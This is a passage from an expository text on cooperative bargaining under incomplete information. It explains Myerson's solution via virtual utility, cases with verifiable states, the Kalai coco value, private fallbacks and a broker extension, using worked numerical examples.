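Tossing a coin to decide who dictates the terms can be inefficient even when everyone has complete information. In another of Salamanca's examples, a seller has no use for a good worth $10 to the buyer, and a tax takes 60% of the seller's income above $5. A buyer who could dictate would take the good for free. A seller who could dictate would charge $10 and keep $7 after tax. The coin toss therefore gives the seller $3.50 and the buyer $5 on average, while a price of $5 gives each of them $5.

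Myerson's *extension* axiom deals with such cases. If we add options that let the seller avoid the tax, the coin toss gives each side $5 on average and is efficient. The parties could already achieve this result in the original problem by setting a price of $5, so the axiom makes it a solution there too. Nash's solution has a similar property, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that removing options the parties did not choose leaves the solution unchanged.

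When parties have private information, adding options to a bargaining problem can also help keep them honest, so a contract that was efficient in the original problem may be inefficient in the larger one. Myerson uses virtual utility to find additions that keep the contract efficient. His solutions form the smallest set that satisfies probability invariance, extension and random dictatorship.

### Virtual utility

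*Virtual utility* adjusts a type's utility to reflect the cost of preventing other types from imitating it. If types are independent, type tᵢ's virtual utility from a decision d is

vᵢ(d, t) = [(λᵢ(tᵢ) + Σ αᵢ(τ | tᵢ)) uᵢ(d, t) − Σ αᵢ(tᵢ | τ) uᵢ(d, (τ, t₋ᵢ))] / p(tᵢ),

where both sums are over player i's other types τ. Here λᵢ(tᵢ) is the type's weight in the weighted sum of utilities that an incentive-efficient contract maximizes. The number αᵢ(τ | tᵢ) measures how much that sum would rise if we slightly relaxed the requirement that type tᵢ not gain by reporting τ. It is zero if the requirement does not restrict the contract.

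In the example of the good worth $30 or $90, the last inequality above supplies the weights, which are 0.3 for the low-value buyer, 0.7 for the high-value buyer and 1 for the seller. Only the high type is tempted to lie, and the corresponding α is 0.1. The high type's virtual utility is therefore (0.7 + 0.1)u₉₀/0.8, the same as its actual utility. The low type's is

(0.3u₃₀ − 0.1u₉₀)/0.2.

A dollar is still worth 1 to the low type, but the virtual value of the good is (0.3 × 30 − 0.1 × 90)/0.2 = 0, so nothing is lost in virtual terms when the low type goes without it.

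Myerson's solution is an incentive-compatible contract that is both efficient and equitable in virtual utility. We can find it here by dividing the virtual gains equally in each state:

1. If the buyer's value is low, the virtual gain is zero and each side gets zero. If it is high, the virtual gain is $90 and each side gets $45.
2. The seller therefore expects 0.8 × 45 = $36, and the high-value buyer gains $45.
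3. The low-value buyer's virtual utility is zero, so 0.3U₃₀ − 0.1 × 45 = 0, which gives U₃₀ = $15.

These are the same gains as from the coin toss. In general, the weights and the contract depend on each other, so we have to find them together.

### When the state is verifiable at delivery

If an enforcer can observe the state, the parties need no incentive to be honest, so every α is zero and virtual utility is just actual utility rescaled. De Clippel and Minelli (2004), in *Two-person bargaining with verifiable information*, study Myerson's solution in this case and show that an axiomatic characterization still holds.

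When the state is verifiable, Myerson's solution sets the price at half the buyer's value. The two types of buyer gain $15 and $45, as before, and the seller gains $39. So the seller bears all of the $3 loss that occurs without verification.

The loss can be larger when the seller is the informed party. Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, considers a good that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. It is worth $5 to the seller and $6 to the buyer if the quality is high, and $1 and $2 if it is low. Only the seller knows which. Myerson's solution gives them these gains:

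| | Verifiable quality | Unverifiable quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality seller | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Low-quality seller | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Buyer, on average | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Average total | $1.00 | $0.55 |

When quality is verifiable, the buyer and seller always trade, at $5.50 for high quality and $1.50 for low. When it isn't, they still trade at $1.50 if the seller reports low quality, but if the seller reports high quality, they trade only one time in ten, at $6. A low-quality seller who lied would expect to gain 0.1 × (6 − 1) = $0.50, the same as from reporting honestly. A high-quality seller gets the whole gain when they trade, because the good's virtual value to this type is $6, the same as its value to the buyer.

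The laptop example shows how the solutions treat risk when the state is verifiable. The supplier receives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| | Old chip, old components | Old chip, new components | New chip, old components | New chip, new components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution in each state | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Myerson | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

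Myerson's solution gives the supplier a third of the average profit for the chip it has. This insures the supplier against uncertainty about the manufacturer's components, but not against having an old chip, because the supplier already knows which chip it has. Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays the supplier the same for either chip, and here it matches the ex ante Nash solution.

De Clippel and colleagues also ask which contract the parties would reach by bargaining. In their game, both parties propose contracts at the same time, and each then decides whether to insist on its own proposal. If neither insists, a coin toss decides between the proposals. If only one insists, its proposal usually prevails, but negotiations may still fail. If both insist, they get nothing.

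They study equilibria in which the parties always agree, and let the risk from insisting alone shrink to zero. Under mild conditions, every interim-efficient contract that can result in the limit is a solution in Myerson's sense. This excludes Harsanyi and Selten's solution in the laptop example. The Nash solution in each state, which is usually inefficient, can also result unless a player's offers can signal only what that player knows.

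Pęski (2024) studies another bargaining game, in which a randomly chosen party proposes a mechanism for allocating a single good with payments. If the other party refuses, a new round begins. Both parties have private information. When each has two possible types, each party's ex ante expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

### Threats and the coco value

So far, each party gets nothing if they fail to agree. In some games, a party could also hurt the other. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's *cooperative-competitive value*, or *coco value*, takes such threats into account for two players who can pay each other money. In their 2013 article, player i's coco value is

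½ Σ p(t) max (u₁ + u₂) + ½ Val(uᵢ − uⱼ).

The first term is half the largest joint payoff the players could achieve by sharing all their information. In the second term, Val is player i's expected payoff in a purely competitive game where each player tries to maximize their own payoff minus the other's.

For the good worth $30 or $90, the competitive game has a value of zero, so each side gets $39. If the seller could also carry out a threat that would cost the buyer $10 and the seller $4, the seller would have an advantage of $6 in the competitive game. The seller's coco value would rise to (78 + 6)/2 = $42, and the buyer's would fall to $36.

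Kalai and Kalai define the value only ex ante. Salamanca explains that an interim version is hard to define because the competitive game may have several optimal strategies that treat a player's types differently. Kalai and Kalai conjectured that their value was closely related to Myerson's solution when information becomes verifiable. Salamanca proves that the two give each player the same ex ante expected utility in that case. For example, the buyer's gains of $15 and $45 have an ex ante expected value of $39.

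The equivalence can fail without verification. To reach a total of $78, the parties must always trade, and a high-value buyer must then gain at least $60 more than a low-value one. If the low-value buyer must not lose, then by the inequality above the seller gets at most 72 − 0.7 × 60 = $30, less than the coco value of $39.

Each party's payoff without an agreement, its fallback, may also be private. Van Damme and Lang (2025), in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, study this case when everyone knows that disagreement is inefficient. The Nash solution normally gives a party more if its fallback is better. But if the parties always agree, a party can exaggerate its fallback without risk, so a contract that rewarded such claims would encourage lying. They prove that if the efficient outcomes form a straight line, no type's expected utility from an ex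 post efficient mechanism can depend on the fallbacks. The result also holds for curved frontiers if the fallbacks are independent or one party has at most two types.

### More than two people

In another 1984 article, Myerson extended his solution to larger groups. The extended solution gives each type its expected *Shapley value* in virtual utility. With ordinary transferable utility, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds when people join the group in random order.

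De Clippel tests this extension by adding a broker to the sale of the good worth $30 or $90. The broker's participation lets the parties share the full $78 without worrying about lies. Myerson's solution then gives the two types of buyer $15 and $45 and the seller $39, but gives the broker nothing. This is because what the buyer and seller could achieve alone is calculated using virtual utilities from the three-person contract, in which honesty is no longer a problem, as though the pair did not need the broker.

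Salamanca's alternative lets the broker, seller and buyer each dictate with probability 1/3, while the other two can fall back on their own agreement. Without the broker, the buyer and seller would share $75 on average, so the broker could demand $3 when dictating. The broker therefore expects $1, the seller $38, and the two types of buyer $15 and $45. The broker's fee comes entirely from the seller, the only one who needs help to obtain the full surplus. De Clippel gets the same division from a game in which the players make proposals in random order.

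The random-dictator alternative does not remove every objection to Myerson's solution. In an example from Salamanca's article on the Harsanyi value, any two of three people can carry out a project that costs $10. The project is worth $10 to each of the first two. It is worth $10 to the third with probability 0.9 and $5 otherwise, and only the third knows which. The first two could gain $5 each by working together. If either worked with the third instead, tossing a coin to choose the dictator would give the uninformed partner only $4.50. Myerson's solution still gives the first two $3.33 each, while the third gets $3.33 or $1.67, depending on type. Salamanca considers this too generous to the third person and acknowledges that the same criticism applies to the random-dictator alternative.
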